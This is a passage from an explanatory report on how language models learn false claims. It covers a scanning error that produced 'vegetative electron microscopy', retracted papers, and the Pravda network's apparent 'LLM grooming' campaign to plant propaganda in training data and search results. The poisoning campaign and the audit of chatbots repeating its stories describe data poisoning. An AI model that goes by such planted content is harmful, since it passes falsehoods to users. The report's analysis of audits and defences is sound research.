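Researchers have traced a few errors in released models to their probable sources. One is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them apparently read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers.

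To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

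The inference is reasonable but indirect. GPT-3 was also much larger than the two earlier models and could memorise more, so the training data may not be the whole explanation. The test measured only how the models continued a text, so it doesn't show that a model would describe the technique as real to someone who asked about it.

Even so, the case fits the prediction that obscure errors are easy to learn. Before the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" spread, nobody had a reason to write that no such thing exists, so the early models' training text probably contained nothing to contradict it. Rebuttals now exist, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every page with the phrase would remove them too.

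Source attribution would not have fully solved this problem either. A pipeline working from the faulty scan would attribute "vegetative electron microscopy" to a 1950s paper that never used the phrase. A scanning error can create a false record like this without anyone being dishonest.

### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the text online and adds a notice that the findings are unreliable. These notices closely resemble the warnings in the Negation Neglect experiments. Mayne and colleagues ran some rough, unpublished tests of whether released models treat retracted papers the same way. In some cases, a model gave the retracted finding when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself.

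Negation Neglect would predict this, but there are other explanations. The training text may include pre-retraction copies of the paper with no notice attached, along with news stories and later papers that cite the finding as fact. A model could have learned the claim from those and the retraction from the journal's page. Commentary on the retraction can also state directly that the finding is wrong, which would make a model less likely to repeat it. The researchers dropped the idea because they could not separate these effects.

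### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some organisations may be repeating false claims online specifically to influence language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model, summarises the best-known case. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Later investigators called it the Pravda network and counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They concluded that its main aim was apparently to get its articles into training data, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming", since it did little to attract human readers. A 2025 audit of 10 leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

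If the network's articles averaged 500 tokens, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. As with other false claims, their share of the text about a particular story should matter more than their share of the whole corpus. Ordinary reporting on a major battle would greatly outnumber the network's articles, but the network might have written nearly everything about an incident it invented.

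A chatbot can also repeat a story without having learned it in training. Many chatbots search the web and put the pages they find into the model's prompt. If only the network has written about an invented incident, a search will probably return its pages, and the chatbot may summarise them even if none were in its training text. Training and search both lead to the most errors on obscure stories, so counting false answers alone doesn't show which one caused them. This is the main reason to doubt that the one-third figure shows successful grooming. The figure also depends heavily on which questions the auditors asked.

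Repeating an audit does not show whether a chatbot's answers come from its model or from the web pages it searches. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) describes two audits, in October 2023 and May 2024, of what three chatbots connected to search engines said about Russia's war in Ukraine. Between the audits, Google replaced the model behind its chatbot, and the searchable web pages will have changed too, so any change in that chatbot's answers could have come from either.

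Auditors could test whether a model's false answers come from web search or from its training data by asking it the same questions with search on and off. If the false answers disappeared with search off, the search results would be the likely cause. If they remained, auditors could try an older model whose training ended before the story first appeared. An older model that gave the same false answer must have guessed it from the question or from similar stories.

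Falsehoods learned in training and falsehoods retrieved by search need different remedies. The TildeOpen developers left the network's sites out of their training data, along with other domains sanctioned under EU law. That keeps the articles from influencing the model's weights, but a chatbot built on the model could still find them through a search engine. Recording sources in the training data has the same limitation, although a model that had learned to discount claims from certain publishers might also discount them when they appear in a prompt.

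### What open training data would add

Researchers could trace "vegetative electron microscopy" to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named that collection in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. When a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell how often a false claim appeared in training, how many rebuttals appeared with it, or whether the developer later trained the model to reject it. They therefore can't tell which of these explains a correct answer.

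Open models such as OLMo3, whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved during training, remove much of this uncertainty. Researchers could count the passages that assert a misconception, deny it or attribute it to someone, and track how the model's answers change as it is trained on those passages. They could then compare the base model with the finished assistant to see what post-training changed. For retracted papers, they could check whether the training data contains a copy without the retraction notice.

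Counting passages by searching for fixed phrases would miss paraphrases, as the bushfire experiment showed. Even an accurate count would not prove that frequency causes belief, because common misconceptions also differ from rare ones in how plausible they sound and how often people rebut them. To test whether it does, researchers would have to remove the passages that repeat a misconception and retrain the model, or at least continue training from a copy saved before it had trained on most of them.
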